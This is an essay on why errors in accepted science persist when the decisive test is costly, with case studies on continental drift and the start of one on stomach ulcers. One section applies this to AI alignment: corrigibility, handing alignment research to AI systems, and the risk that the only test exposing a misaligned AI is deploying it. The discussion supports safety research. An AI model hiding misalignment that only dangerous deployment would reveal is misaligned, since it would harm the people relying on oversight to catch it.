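# How Established Errors Get Corrected When the Decisive Test Is Costly

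## Decisive tests, what they cost, and how an error gets corrected

Scientists correct errors in accepted knowledge chiefly by repeating one another's studies and running new tests. Scholars have long counted this self-correction among the hallmarks of science, usually citing the sociologist Robert Merton's 1942 work on the subject. Often someone repeats a mistaken study, gets a different answer, and the record changes, but this can be slow. Geologists rejected continental drift for about half a century, doctors treated stomach ulcers for decades without recognizing the bacterium that causes most of them, and hospitals gave some treatments to great numbers of patients before a good trial found them useless or harmful.

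Errors persist partly because someone has to do the work of correcting them. *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* points out that the main tool for this, replication (collecting new data while closely following the original method), takes a lot of money and time. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, Ioannidis (2012) cites a search of every paper published since 1900 in the 100 most-cited psychology journals, which found that only 1.07% were replications. Fewer than one in five of those repeated the original method directly, and fewer than half came from entirely new investigators. The search may have missed some replications, but Ioannidis doubts that the true share exceeds 5%.

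How many errors survive as a result is much harder to say. Ioannidis borrows a calculation that assumes one in ten of the effects psychologists look for is real and that their studies detect a real effect 35% of the time. Out of 1,000 studies, 100 then look for real effects and 35 of them succeed, while the other 900 produce 45 false positives at the usual 5% error rate. So 45 of 80 positive findings, or 56%, are false, and almost nobody checks them. The result depends heavily on the one-in-ten assumption, and Ioannidis gives a range of 30% to 95% for false claims that nobody has challenged, so the count of replications is firmer evidence.

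### What a decisive test is, and what stands in its way

A decisive test is an observation or experiment whose result would lead most informed people on both sides of a dispute to agree. In the 1830s, the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled later, and found that the death rate was 76% higher among those bled early. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) use this episode in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* to show that a profession can remain unpersuaded by good figures. Louis's evidence was strong but not decisive, because physicians of the time relied on bedside experience and would not give up a treatment because of another doctor's numbers. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in its 1942 edition.

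In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people who received different treatments for whatever reasons they or their doctors had. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only in the treatment. Researchers used both methods to test radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer that removes the chest muscles along with the breast. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published an observational comparison of matched patients from the Cleveland Clinic, in which women lived no longer after the radical operation than after much smaller ones. This did not settle the question, because matching can only balance traits that somebody recorded, and a sceptic could always suppose that the groups differed in some other way. A randomized trial removes that objection, and one that reported in 1981 supported Crile's finding. Mortality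 was the same, and survivors were in far better condition after the smaller operation.

A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. Doctors call it a surrogate endpoint, as when they measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. People use proxies because the real outcome is slow, rare or dangerous to observe, and a proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it is linked to that outcome.

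The cost of a test, as the term runs from here on, is everything that stands in the way of running it:

- Money. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 50 important studies and cut the list to 18, largely because of the expense, according to *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research*.
- Time. A trial that compares death rates after two cancer operations cannot report until enough years have gone by.
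- Missing instruments. Before Galileo's telescope observations, which began in 1609, no astronomer could see the phases of Venus, which the Earth-centred system had great trouble explaining.
- Ethical limits. Nobody may assign people by lot to smoke for thirty years.
- Unwilling participants. Leading breast-cancer surgeons fought the mastectomy trial, and the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal likened such trials to Russian roulette.
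- Danger. Letting a powerful AI system act where it could do serious harm would show whether it does, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, rule that test out as unsafe.

This broad definition of cost has a precedent in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who measured the testability of a hypothesis in "money, time, energy, thought". *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) identifies the phrase as one of his recurring formulas. One kind of cost cannot always be traded for another. More money shortens some waits and buys some instruments, but it does not remove an ethical limit.

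Consensus, finally, means the share of a field's established members who hold a view, together with their influence over funding, hiring and publication. Akerlof and Michaillat count only the fraction of tenured scientists who adhere to a theory. The definition here includes influence because a majority that controls the grants can decide which tests are run.

### Three delays

After someone seriously challenges an accepted belief that is in fact wrong, the error's remaining life falls into three stretches:

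- the delay before the test, from the serious challenge until a decisive test reports;
- the delay before agreement, from the decisive result until most specialists accept it;
- the delay before practice changes, from specialist agreement until what people do matches it.

Each historical case below includes these timings. Dividing the time into these periods lets us compare cases from geology and medicine, but it is not a theory of how science progresses. The periods overlap in practice. For example, some doctors drop a treatment long before their specialty does.

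Radical mastectomy shows how the measured delay before a decisive test depends on which objection is counted as the first serious challenge. Surgeons in the United States had used the operation since 1892. If Crile's 1961 paper counts as that challenge, the delay was twenty years, and more than ten of them passed before the trial began. In 1968, 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer were still radical mastectomies. An earlier serious challenge would make the measured delay longer, and the measure leaves out the years when nobody objected.

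Agreement is harder to date than a trial report because scientists change their minds in private. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collects 13 statements by psychologists who had lost confidence in their own published findings. In an accompanying survey, such doubts were surprisingly common among researchers and rarely made public. Thirteen volunteers are weak evidence of how a field changes its mind, but if the survey is roughly right, researchers will tend to reach a consensus some time before it becomes public.

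### When a test is worth running

Money and instruments explain some of the delay before the test. The rest depends on whether the people who could run the test think it worth the trouble, and a simple rule from decision theory captures most of that judgement. A test is worth running when

p × q × L > C

where p is the probability that the accepted view is wrong, q is the chance that the test shows it if so, L is the loss that correction would avoid, and C is the cost of the test. L and C have to be in the same unit, whether dollars or years of life. The left side is the expected gain from testing.

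*Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) credits Peirce with an economic model, published in 1879, of how scientists should choose among research projects. Peirce's *Economy of Research*, a short passage on the same theme, doesn't include the formula above but weighs value against cost in the same way. Peirce observed that as knowledge of a subject grows fuller, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster, so it may happen that "it does not pay to get any information on a given subject".

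Suppose that L is 1,000, C is 20 and the test is perfect, so that q is 1. The test is worth running only if p × 1,000 exceeds 20, which means p must be above 2%. A field that puts p at 1% expects to gain 10 from a test that costs 20, so it will not run the test. It makes this choice whether or not the accepted view is true. If the view is wrong, the field has saved 20 and lost 1,000, even though nobody in it has made a mistake in reasoning.

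The threshold is C ÷ (q × L), so it moves in proportion to the cost:

| Cost of the test (C) | Chance the test shows the error (q) | Loss avoided (L) | Test pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |

Researchers who put the probability p that the established view is wrong at 1% will run the test if it costs 5. If it costs 200, they would not run it even if they thought p was one in six.

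This can easily lead to a consensus that is never tested. Most scientists have not examined most of what their field believes, so they set p partly by looking at their colleagues. This is sensible, since agreement among many competent people is normally evidence. But if those colleagues set p the same way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. If everyone arrives at 1%, no one runs the test, and p stays at 1%. A single dissenter who puts p at 5% would expect a gain of 50 and would pay 20 for the test. If the dissenter needs a grant, though, the decision is made by people who put p at 1%, and by their own estimate they are right to refuse.

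Private incentives raise the threshold further, because the researcher who runs the test bears most of C but gets only a small share of L. If overturning the view is worth 1,000 to everybody but the credit for it is worth only 50 to the researcher, running the test is in their interest only when p is above 40%. Ioannidis describes psychologists making roughly this calculation when they wonder whether refuting a colleague is worth the scarce time and the headaches. Ioannidis also mentions an exception that fits this reasoning. In some fields, such as work linking genes to diseases, refutations of a celebrated finding come out quickly because the attention makes them rewarding and the studies are quick and easy to do.

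A weak but inexpensive proxy can be worth running when the decisive test is not. Suppose a proxy costs 1 and would expose the error 20% of the time. At p = 1% the expected gain is 2, so the field runs it. If the accepted view passes, p should fall only to about 0.8%, because a false view would pass four times in five. That still moves p a little further below the 2% at which the field would run the decisive test. Several such passes can seem like strong evidence, even though each should lower p only slightly.

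The rule ignores the reassurance that a passed test brings, which can be worth a lot before an irreversible decision. It also ignores false alarms, in which a flawed test overturns a sound view. If the chance of that is 1% and the harm is again 1,000, the expected harm at p = 1% is 9.9, which cancels nearly all of the expected gain of 10. Some reluctance to reopen settled questions is therefore reasonable. A test that satisfies the rule may still have to wait, because Peirce advised starting with the study that offers the highest return and moving to the next only when returns have evened out.

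A field gets out of this position when one of the four quantities changes. A new instrument can cut C from prohibitive to modest, as the telescope did. Outside evidence can raise p without anyone testing the view directly. In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) expect an established false claim to produce inconsistencies with other facts until the field has to re-examine it. They are describing modest claims that rest on a dozen or two studies, and the mechanism works only if the claim bears on other facts that people check.

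### Why the question matters for AI alignment

Alignment is the question of whether an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and a system is corrigible if it accepts, and helps with, being corrected by people. Some researchers hope to hand much of the work on alignment to AI systems that are only roughly right and open to correction, because further work will find their errors as it does in science. The best-known version of this idea is in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which argues that a sufficiently corrigible AI system will help make itself and its successors more corrigible, so developers can aim for a broad basin instead of an exact point. Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposes building a system good enough to help find better alignment techniques, instead of solving the problem once and for all. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely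 automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks the plan could fail in many ways but still wants people to try extremely hard to make it work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* extends the hope from corrigibility to wisdom and competence, but concedes that it is unclear how easily a system could get into such a basin. Checking an AI system's research is fairly easy where public benchmarks can serve as proxies, as Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (August 2026) notes they can for deception. For errors that no benchmark measures, the hope depends on how difficult or dangerous it is to find them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science corrects itself well where hypotheses are easy to test, but that in alignment the test that would expose an error may be the deployment of a misaligned system.

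## Continental drift, 1912 to 1970

In 1900 most geologists believed that continents do not move sideways. They thought that the Earth had formed hot and was shrinking as it cooled, which buckled the crust into mountains. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought that the shrinking had also broken up a giant early landmass, parts of which collapsed to become ocean floor while old sea beds became dry land. In the United States, James Dwight Dana taught that continents and oceans had kept the same positions since the crust solidified, and that mountains rose along the continents' edges, where the pressure was greatest.

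Both schools had to explain why fossils of the same animals and plants are found on opposite sides of deep oceans. According to Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016), those who thought the oceans were permanent proposed narrow land bridges and island arcs that rose and later sank. Those who followed Suess thought the land in between had sunk, separating the populations.

The theory that the Earth was shrinking faced serious objections before most geologists had heard of drift. Fano and Macchia summarize them in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*. Some mountain belts are so heavily folded that their layers would extend for hundreds of miles if laid flat, which is more folding than cooling could produce. Physicists had found that radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, so nobody could still assume that the Earth was steadily cooling.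 Surveyors had also found good evidence for isostasy, the principle that the crust floats on a denser, slowly yielding layer and rises or sinks until it is in balance. That idea dated back to a mid-nineteenth-century survey of northern India, which found that the Himalayas exerted less gravitational pull than expected for their size, most likely because light rock lay beneath them.

Isostasy also made sunken land bridges hard to believe in, because continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock of the ocean floor. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist and polar explorer, made this objection himself. In a chapter on the older theories in the third edition of his book, Wegener (1922) argued, among other things, that cooling could not explain the compression of the Alps. An American geologist who rejected drift in 1930 therefore had no sound alternative.

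### Wegener's evidence and his missing force

Wegener first presented his theory in 1912, published a book on it in 1915 and revised the book three times. He proposed that the continents had been joined for several hundred million years in a single landmass, Pangaea, which then split into pieces that drifted apart. Others, including the cartographer Abraham Ortelius in 1596, had already noticed that Brazil fits into the curve of Africa. *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes how Wegener went further by assembling evidence from several sciences whose specialists had ignored it.

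Closing the Atlantic on a map lines up the Cape Fold Belt in South Africa with the Sierra de la Ventana in Argentina, and the Karoo rocks of South Africa with those of the Paraná Basin in South America, though the match is imperfect. The fossil plant *Glossopteris* occurs in South America, Africa, Antarctica, India and Australia. Coal and fossil corals lie in parts of Europe and North America that are now too cold for coral. Glaciers about 280 million years ago left traces over almost half the Earth, including some of its hottest deserts. In Wegener's reconstruction, these traces cluster around the South Pole, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

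The ice was much harder to explain away than the coastlines or the fossils. A sceptic could attribute the fit of the coastlines to chance and, by ignoring isostasy, could explain the fossils with a land bridge. But a land bridge could not explain glaciers in the tropics, and a colder Earth would not have had enough water in its oceans to make so much ice. Even Wegener's critics were impressed by this part of the case.

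Wegener could say much less about what moves the continents. He suggested tidal forces and a slight push away from the poles caused by the Earth's rotation. Krause (2007), in *Die Polfluchtkraft*, considers this push an essential part of his thinking. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed with a few calculations that such forces were far too weak. In 1924 Jeffreys also argued from earthquake records that the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, is too stiff to let the crust move. In the last edition of his book, in 1929, Wegener admitted that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". He was also wrong about how continents move, since he imagined them ploughing through the ocean floor like icebreakers.

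### The Greenland longitudes

Wegener had a direct test. If Greenland is moving away from Europe, its longitude must be changing, and observers can work out longitude by comparing local time, read from the stars, with Greenwich time. Expeditions had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, in East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. Wegener inferred from these readings a westward drift of about thirty metres a year, according to the 1934 newspaper report *Wegener Theory*. But the old expeditions had worked out Greenwich time by observing the Moon, and that method can easily be wrong by hundreds of metres.

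Radio time signals promised better measurements of longitude. Two Danish observers, Jensen and Gabel-Jørgensen, used them to fix the longitude of Qôrnoq, on Greenland's west coast, in 1922 and 1927, and their readings differed by 0.9 seconds of time. At that latitude, one second of time is about 200 metres on the ground. Greenland therefore seemed to have moved 180 metres in five years, or 36 metres a year, and Wegener took this as proof of drift.

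Salomon-Calvi (1931), a supporter of drift, consulted people who knew the instruments. *Epeirophorese* prints a long reply from Kohlschütter, a specialist in Potsdam, who reckoned that the known irregularities in radio time could not total more than 0.1 seconds. Kohlschütter was troubled by the "personal equation", an observer's habitual lag in noting the moment a star crosses the wire in the telescope. Two observers usually differ by 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but two famous astronomers had once differed by a whole second. Gabel-Jørgensen had used a micrometer that removes the lag and Jensen had not, and nobody seemed to have compared the two men. Kohlschütter still thought a real movement very probable.

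Livländer, who reviewed the longitude evidence in 1930, wrote that repeating the 1927 reading once after a few years would settle the question. Salomon-Calvi hoped for an answer by 1932, but he saw that a change in longitude would prove drift while the lack of one would not disprove it.

Wegener died on the Greenland ice in 1930. Two years later the Norwegian Hans Jelstrup measured Sabine Island with modern instruments and placed it 615 metres west of its 1870 position. After allowing generously for error, he attributed 250 metres of this to real movement, about four metres a year, and a 1934 newspaper report presented the result as valuable confirmation of Wegener's views. But Jelstrup had compared his own good reading with a poor one from 1870. The Danish Geodetic Survey then made the comparison that Livländer had asked for. In 1936 it measured Qôrnoq again, on the same pillar and with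 a first-class instrument, and got practically the same longitude as in 1927. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) records that the Survey's director blamed the earlier differences on observational error.

Astronomers first measured the speed of the continents in the 1980s, by timing the arrival of signals from distant quasars at widely separated telescopes. Works in Progress gives a range of 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, which satellite positioning later confirmed. It takes Wegener's figure for Greenland to be ten metres a year and calls it a hundredfold overestimate, but by its own range that figure was at least 200 times too high. The 36 metres a year from Qôrnoq was between 700 and 2,400 times too high.

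The table shows how long the instruments of the 1920s would have needed to detect the true movement, assuming that Greenland moves away from Europe at 2 centimetres a year, which is about right for the North Atlantic. It converts each error that Salomon-Calvi's correspondents described into metres at Qôrnoq.

| Error in a longitude reading | Seconds of time | Metres on the ground | Years of drift needed to equal it |
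|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error of the 1927 reading | 0.008 | 1.6 | 80 |
| Irregularities in radio time, worst case | 0.1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Two observers' lags, usual difference | 0.1 to 0.3 | 20 to 60 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Two observers' lags, largest known difference | 1 | 200 | 10,000 |

The stated error includes only the scatter between nights, so the second row is more realistic. On that estimate, the movement would have taken a thousand years to equal the error, and a convincing result would have needed two or three times as long. Between 1927 and 1936 Greenland probably moved about 18 centimetres, equivalent to less than a thousandth of a second of time.

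So the Danish measurement disproved Wegener's speed but had no bearing on whether continents move. In the rule for when a test is worth running, q is the chance that the test exposes the error, and here it was close to zero. Livländer had already found that the distance between America and Europe changed by minus 21 centimetres a year, give or take 28, and concluded that any drift must be well under a metre a year. More money would not have helped in 1930, because no instrument then was precise enough to detect the drift.

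### New York, 1926, and the reasons for rejection

Geologists were hostile to Wegener well before the Greenland results failed. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes contemporary critics, including the geologist P. Lake, who wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York, which many accounts treat as the moment when American geologists closed the question. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago listed eighteen objections there. *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Oreskes's work, reports his complaint that geologists would have to forget everything they had learned in seventy years.

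In *American Intransigence* (2007), Newman disputes the importance of the symposium. He argues that American geologists had discussed drift extensively before 1926 and that the meeting mattered little compared with a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. He also denies that those papers were strong enough to justify rejecting every form of the idea. In his account, a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion organized the final rejection, and Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert completed it with coordinated articles in the *Geological Society of America Bulletin* in 1932. Willis used long, narrow land bridges to explain the fossils. The fossils were the only evidence for these bridges, which also violated isostasy, so the opponents' case was indeed weak on this point. Newman's stronger claim, that a handful of people swung the profession, is harder to establish, because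 many American geologists may have been ready to agree with them anyway.

The sequence of events suggests that a mechanism helped geologists accept continental drift but was not what they were waiting for. The textbook explanation is that they rejected drift because nobody had a force strong enough to move a continent. That objection was serious, and Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak. But by 1929 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a better candidate, slow convection currents in the mantle that carry the continents along, and most geologists still did not accept drift. Convection was open to dispute as long as Jeffreys maintained that the mantle was too stiff. He still maintained this decades later, and critics were citing him against convection in 1974, by which time most geologists had accepted moving continents.

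Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, rejects the textbook explanation. She argues that drift conflicted with the basic standards by which American geologists worked, and the conflict took three main forms:

- American geologists prized a method that kept several hypotheses in play and distrusted anyone who argued for a single grand theory. Wegener, who had a theory first and collected support for it, looked like a bad scientist.
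- They used a simple mathematical model of isostasy, due to John Henry Pratt, which had served them well in surveying. Drift would compress the crust and thicken it in places, which fitted a rival model by George Airy better.
- They inferred past climates from fossils on the assumption that the Earth had worked in the past much as it does now. If continents had wandered through climate zones and changed the ocean currents, those inferences were in doubt.

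Her account helps to explain why Americans were more hostile to drift than Europeans. The lack of a mechanism cannot explain the difference, since it was missing everywhere. Fano and Macchia accept much of the history but deny that the Americans' reasons were good, because data that fit Pratt's model do not rule out Airy's. They also cite the philosopher Ronald Giere, who noted that Rollin Chamberlin was the son of the man who had set out the method of multiple working hypotheses. Giere found him much keener to defend his father's theory of the Earth's origin than his father's method. If Giere is right, some of the appeals to scientific standards hid ordinary professional interests.

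Where geologists worked also affected how they judged drift. The historian Henry Frankel, whose account Works in Progress follows, notes that geologists had no standard way of taking notes and usually studied rocks near home, so they trusted people they knew and gave weight to puzzles they had seen themselves. North American rocks presented few puzzles that drift would solve. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists had research interests in the southern hemisphere, where the evidence of ancient ice was strongest.

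The South African geologist Alexander du Toit travelled through South America comparing its rock layers with those at home. He published the comparison in 1927 and followed it in 1937 with *Our Wandering Continents*. The Swiss geologist Émile Argand had accepted drift after reading the first edition of Wegener's book. Most European geologists did not accept the theory, but a minority kept working on it, as did a larger fraction of geologists in the southern hemisphere. This pattern supports Frankel, though it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rocks and how much from training.

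A geologist can disbelieve a theory and still think it worth investigating, so whether the rejection of drift was reasonable depends a lot on what rejection means. The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber asked in a 2012 paper whether drift was worth investigating. One can hold that disbelief in 1930 was reasonable, because the proposed forces were weak and the longitude measurements doubtful, but that refusing to investigate the idea was unreasonable.

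Fano and Macchia go further and try to calculate how probable drift was on the evidence of the early 1930s. They start from a low prior probability of 5%, to allow for how speculative it was. Then they estimate how likely each kind of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false:

| Evidence | If drift is true | If drift is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
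| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct sign of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American data favouring Pratt's isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each column by its prior gives about 0.0013 for drift and 0.0003 against it, so the probability of drift is 81%. They conclude that it was not rational to reject the theory. They say that changing the prior a little makes little difference, but the other entries matter a good deal. If a sceptic in 1930 thought that land bridges and odd climates gave the fossils and the ancient climates each a 0.3 chance of looking as they did without drift, instead of 0.1, the probability of drift would fall to 32%. The fifth row is also doubtful, but correcting it would favour drift. We now know that drift is so slow that longitude readings would show nothing whether or not it was happening, so that row should hardly count against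 it.

A calculation made with hindsight cannot show that geologists were obliged to believe in drift, but it gives much stronger support for investigating it. Even if drift had a 32% chance of being right, or the 5% geologists started from, work like du Toit's was well worth paying for, since it cost little more than a geologist's travel and time. A survey of the ocean floor cost far more, and very few geologists who gave drift a 5% chance would have bought ships to test it.

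### What changed minds, from old rocks to the sea floor

Physicists reopened the question in the 1950s with evidence that few geologists expected. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, and they keep that direction unless something reheats the rock. Their dip angle shows how far from the magnetic pole the rock formed. With new instruments, physicists could measure this very weak magnetism reliably enough to begin plotting where the pole appeared to have been at different times.

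The rocks of one continent gave a path for the magnetic pole that wandered over the globe, which alone might have meant that the pole had moved. But European and North American rocks gave two different paths, a consistent distance apart, and there can't have been two north magnetic poles. The gap between the paths disappears if one closes the Atlantic. Because of this, the British geophysicist Keith Runcorn changed his mind and accepted drift, but most geologists did not. Few of them understood the method and its specialists disagreed, so according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* many preferred to wait and see. The evidence was good, but like Louis's figures on bloodletting, it was not decisive because the people it was meant to persuade did not trust that kind of evidence.

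Meanwhile echo-sounders were showing that a chain of underwater mountains, the mid-ocean ridges, runs through all the oceans. Around 1960 two Americans, the geologist Harry Hess and the geophysicist Robert Dietz, independently proposed that new sea floor forms at these ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. They proposed that currents in the mantle drive the movement and that the continents ride along instead of ploughing through the sea floor. Hess called his 1962 paper "an essay in geopoetry", and nobody had yet found a way to test the idea.

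The test came from magnetic surveys. Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason had mapped a 900-kilometre stretch of sea floor off the west coast of North America and found long parallel stripes where the magnetism was alternately stronger and weaker than average. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed an explanation. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle would point south instead of north. If new floor keeps forming at a ridge, each strip takes on the direction of the field as it cools. Lawrence Morley reached the same conclusion that year, but journals rejected his paper.

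If the sea floor spreads at the same speed on both sides of a ridge, the magnetic stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. While the field keeps its present direction, new rock at the crest forms a matching strip on each side. After a reversal, new rock with the opposite magnetism forms between the two strips and pushes them apart. The width of each stripe should also be proportional to how long the field held that direction. Geologists could measure those durations independently by dating lava flows on land, so they could use the theory to predict the pattern of stripes in advance. If the sea floor did not move, there would be no reason to expect the stripes to match that prediction.

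In 1963 few scientists were convinced, because the dates of the reversals were still rough and the known stripes were not obviously symmetrical. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York published a set of magnetic profiles that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. One of them, known as Eltanin-19, was so symmetrical that it matched its own mirror image. The stripes also matched the dated reversals of the last 3.4 million years if the sea floor had moved outwards at 4.5 centimetres a year on each side. At that speed, 700,000 years without a reversal produces a stripe about 31 kilometres wide on each side.

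By the definition used here, this is the best candidate for the decisive test. The theory had made a risky numerical prediction, and no fixed-continent theory gave any reason to expect the result. The result did not persuade everyone at once. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints an April 1967 report that found geologists split between those who thought the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof.

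Earthquakes provided a second test, independent of magnetism. In many places a ridge is split into segments that are offset sideways and joined by a fault. Geologists usually thought that a single ridge had been sheared apart. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed that the segments had been offset from the start, and that the floor spreading from one segment slid past the floor spreading from the other along the fault, which he called a transform fault.

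The two views predict movement in opposite directions. Suppose a ridge runs north to south, with its southern half offset to the east. If the ridge has been torn apart, the rock south of the fault is moving east relative to the rock north of it. On Wilson's view, between the two segments, the floor north of the fault is moving east from the northern segment and the floor south of it is moving west from the southern one, so the southern rock is moving west relative to the northern rock. In 1967 Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, used seismograph records to determine which way the rock had slipped in ten earthquakes on such faults. All ten matched Wilson's prediction. If each direction had been equally likely, that would happen about once in a thousand tries.

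The third and most direct line of evidence came from the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger*, which began collecting cores from the deep ocean floor in 1968. On a voyage across the South Atlantic, scientists dated the oldest sediment, which lies directly on the volcanic rock, and found that its age rose steadily with distance from the ridge. The increase implied spreading of about 2 centimetres a year on each side. At that rate, floor 1,000 kilometres from the ridge is about 50 million years old. On the older view of permanent oceans, drillers should have found ancient floor everywhere.

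### Who paid for the ships

American geologists who doubted drift did not fund any of these tests to find out whether they were wrong. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes oceanography in the United States before the Second World War as an obscure, underfunded field. By the 1950s the US Navy was supplying nearly 90% of the money for academic oceanography, according to Works in Progress. The Navy wanted to know the terrain in which its submarines would fight, and it hoped crews could use magnetic landmarks on the sea floor to find their position without surfacing or sending out sound.

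Some important instruments were paid for from other budgets. The geophysicist Milsom, drawing on a book by H. W. Menard, says that the US Coast and Geodetic Survey planned the surveys that revealed the stripes in order to map depths, and added the magnetometer only reluctantly. Roger Revelle, head of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, paid for it out of his discretionary budget. The *Eltanin* was a Navy cargo ship converted for Antarctic research under the National Science Foundation, which also paid for the drilling. Sykes used a worldwide network of standard seismographs that governments had set up largely to detect nuclear tests.

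The test became much cheaper because others had built a fleet and a global seismograph network for their own purposes. Scientists who give a rival theory a 5% chance will not build these to examine it. Once they existed, the test required only a magnetometer on a cable and some months of a scientist's time, so it was worth running even for people who thought the theory unlikely.

Oreskes now thinks that military money also did harm. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in May 2025, she argued that the main pieces of plate tectonics were in place in the 1930s and that military secrecy delayed the theory by three decades. Navy rules restricted ocean data to a few people with clearance. Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades* notes that Hess, a wartime naval officer, strongly criticized the secrecy.

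Milsom replies that the key data did not yet exist to be kept secret. Magnetometers that could find the stripes were not available before the war. Kiyoo Wadati had found the sloping zones of deep earthquakes beneath ocean trenches by then, but the seismograph records were so poor that critics could easily doubt him until the new network arrived in the 1960s. Milsom has the better case on the tests that did most to change minds. Researchers also did not date the magnetic reversals until the 1960s, and without those dates they could not have compared the stripes with anything. Secrecy may well have slowed the mapping of the ridges and the spread of Hess's kind of thinking by some years, but three decades seems too long.

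### How quickly geologists changed their minds

After 1966 agreement came quickly. The physicist Trefil says that the scientific community gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years, and Works in Progress dates near-total acceptance to 1970. Matthew Nitecki and three colleagues surveyed geologists in 1977 and reported in *Geology* in 1978 that a large majority accepted the theory. Surveys like this are useful because published papers overrepresent the people most active in the debate. They are less reliable on dates, since geologists looking back in 1977 may well have remembered accepting the winning theory a little earlier than they did.

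A minority continued to reject the theory. In 1974 A. A. and H. A. Meyerhoff were still arguing that the ocean floor dated from the Earth's earliest ages, and some prominent American academics remained unconvinced into the late 1970s. In the Soviet Union Vladimir Beloussov opposed the theory and, according to Milsom, tolerated no dissent. These holdouts did not stop the rest of the field from accepting it, so the idea that a science must wait for its older members to die fits this case badly. Later sections discuss the models behind that idea.

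The dates of the three delays depend on a few choices:

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Wegener's first presentation, 1912 | The Eltanin-19 profile, 1966 | 54 years |
| Before agreement | 1966 | About 1970 | About 4 years |
| Before practice changes | About 1970 | By 1975 | 5 years at most |

The last row is the roughest, because "practice" in geology mostly means teaching and the questions people choose to study. Its end date rests on the judgement in Works in Progress that a North American student of 1925 would have found the field almost unrecognizable in 1975. Some of that change came before 1970, because many geologists had begun to work with the new theory before the doubters conceded.

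Starting the count in the first row at Wegener's 1915 book, or ending it at the earthquake results of 1967, would not change the 54 years much. It matters more that for over thirty of those years nobody had a magnetometer that could have found the stripes, and that for nearly all of them nobody had a dated list of reversals to compare the stripes with. If American geologists had taken drift seriously in 1930, they still could not have run the test that settled the matter, though more of them might have followed du Toit to the southern continents, and they would probably have been quicker to believe Runcorn in the 1950s.

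## Bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, 1940 to 1997

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Up to one person in ten gets one. Most result from infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that burrows under the stomach's mucus, and antibiotics that clear the infection usually cure the ulcer for good. Aspirin and similar painkillers cause most of the others. Until the 1990s nearly all doctors blamed stomach acid and prescribed drugs against it, which healed ulcers but did not stop them from coming back.

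The test that settled the cause of ulcers was much easier to run than the one that settled continental drift, which geologists could not have run before the 1960s. It took about a hundred patients, a few ordinary drugs and about a year of waiting, and doctors had had antibiotics since the 1940s. But to design it, a researcher had to know which bacterium to kill, and few doctors thought there was one.

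### The early sightings and Palmer's biopsies

Pathologists had seen bacteria in ulcerated stomachs by 1875, and Giulio Bizzozero described spiral ones in the 1890s. They could not tell whether the bacteria caused ulcers or settled in existing ones. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces the early attempts to find out. Turck blamed *Bacillus coli*, a common gut bacterium, and Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers could not reproduce either result. Rosenow's remedy was surgery to remove the infected parts, which was dangerous and could never remove them all. By 1940 his theory had lost credibility.

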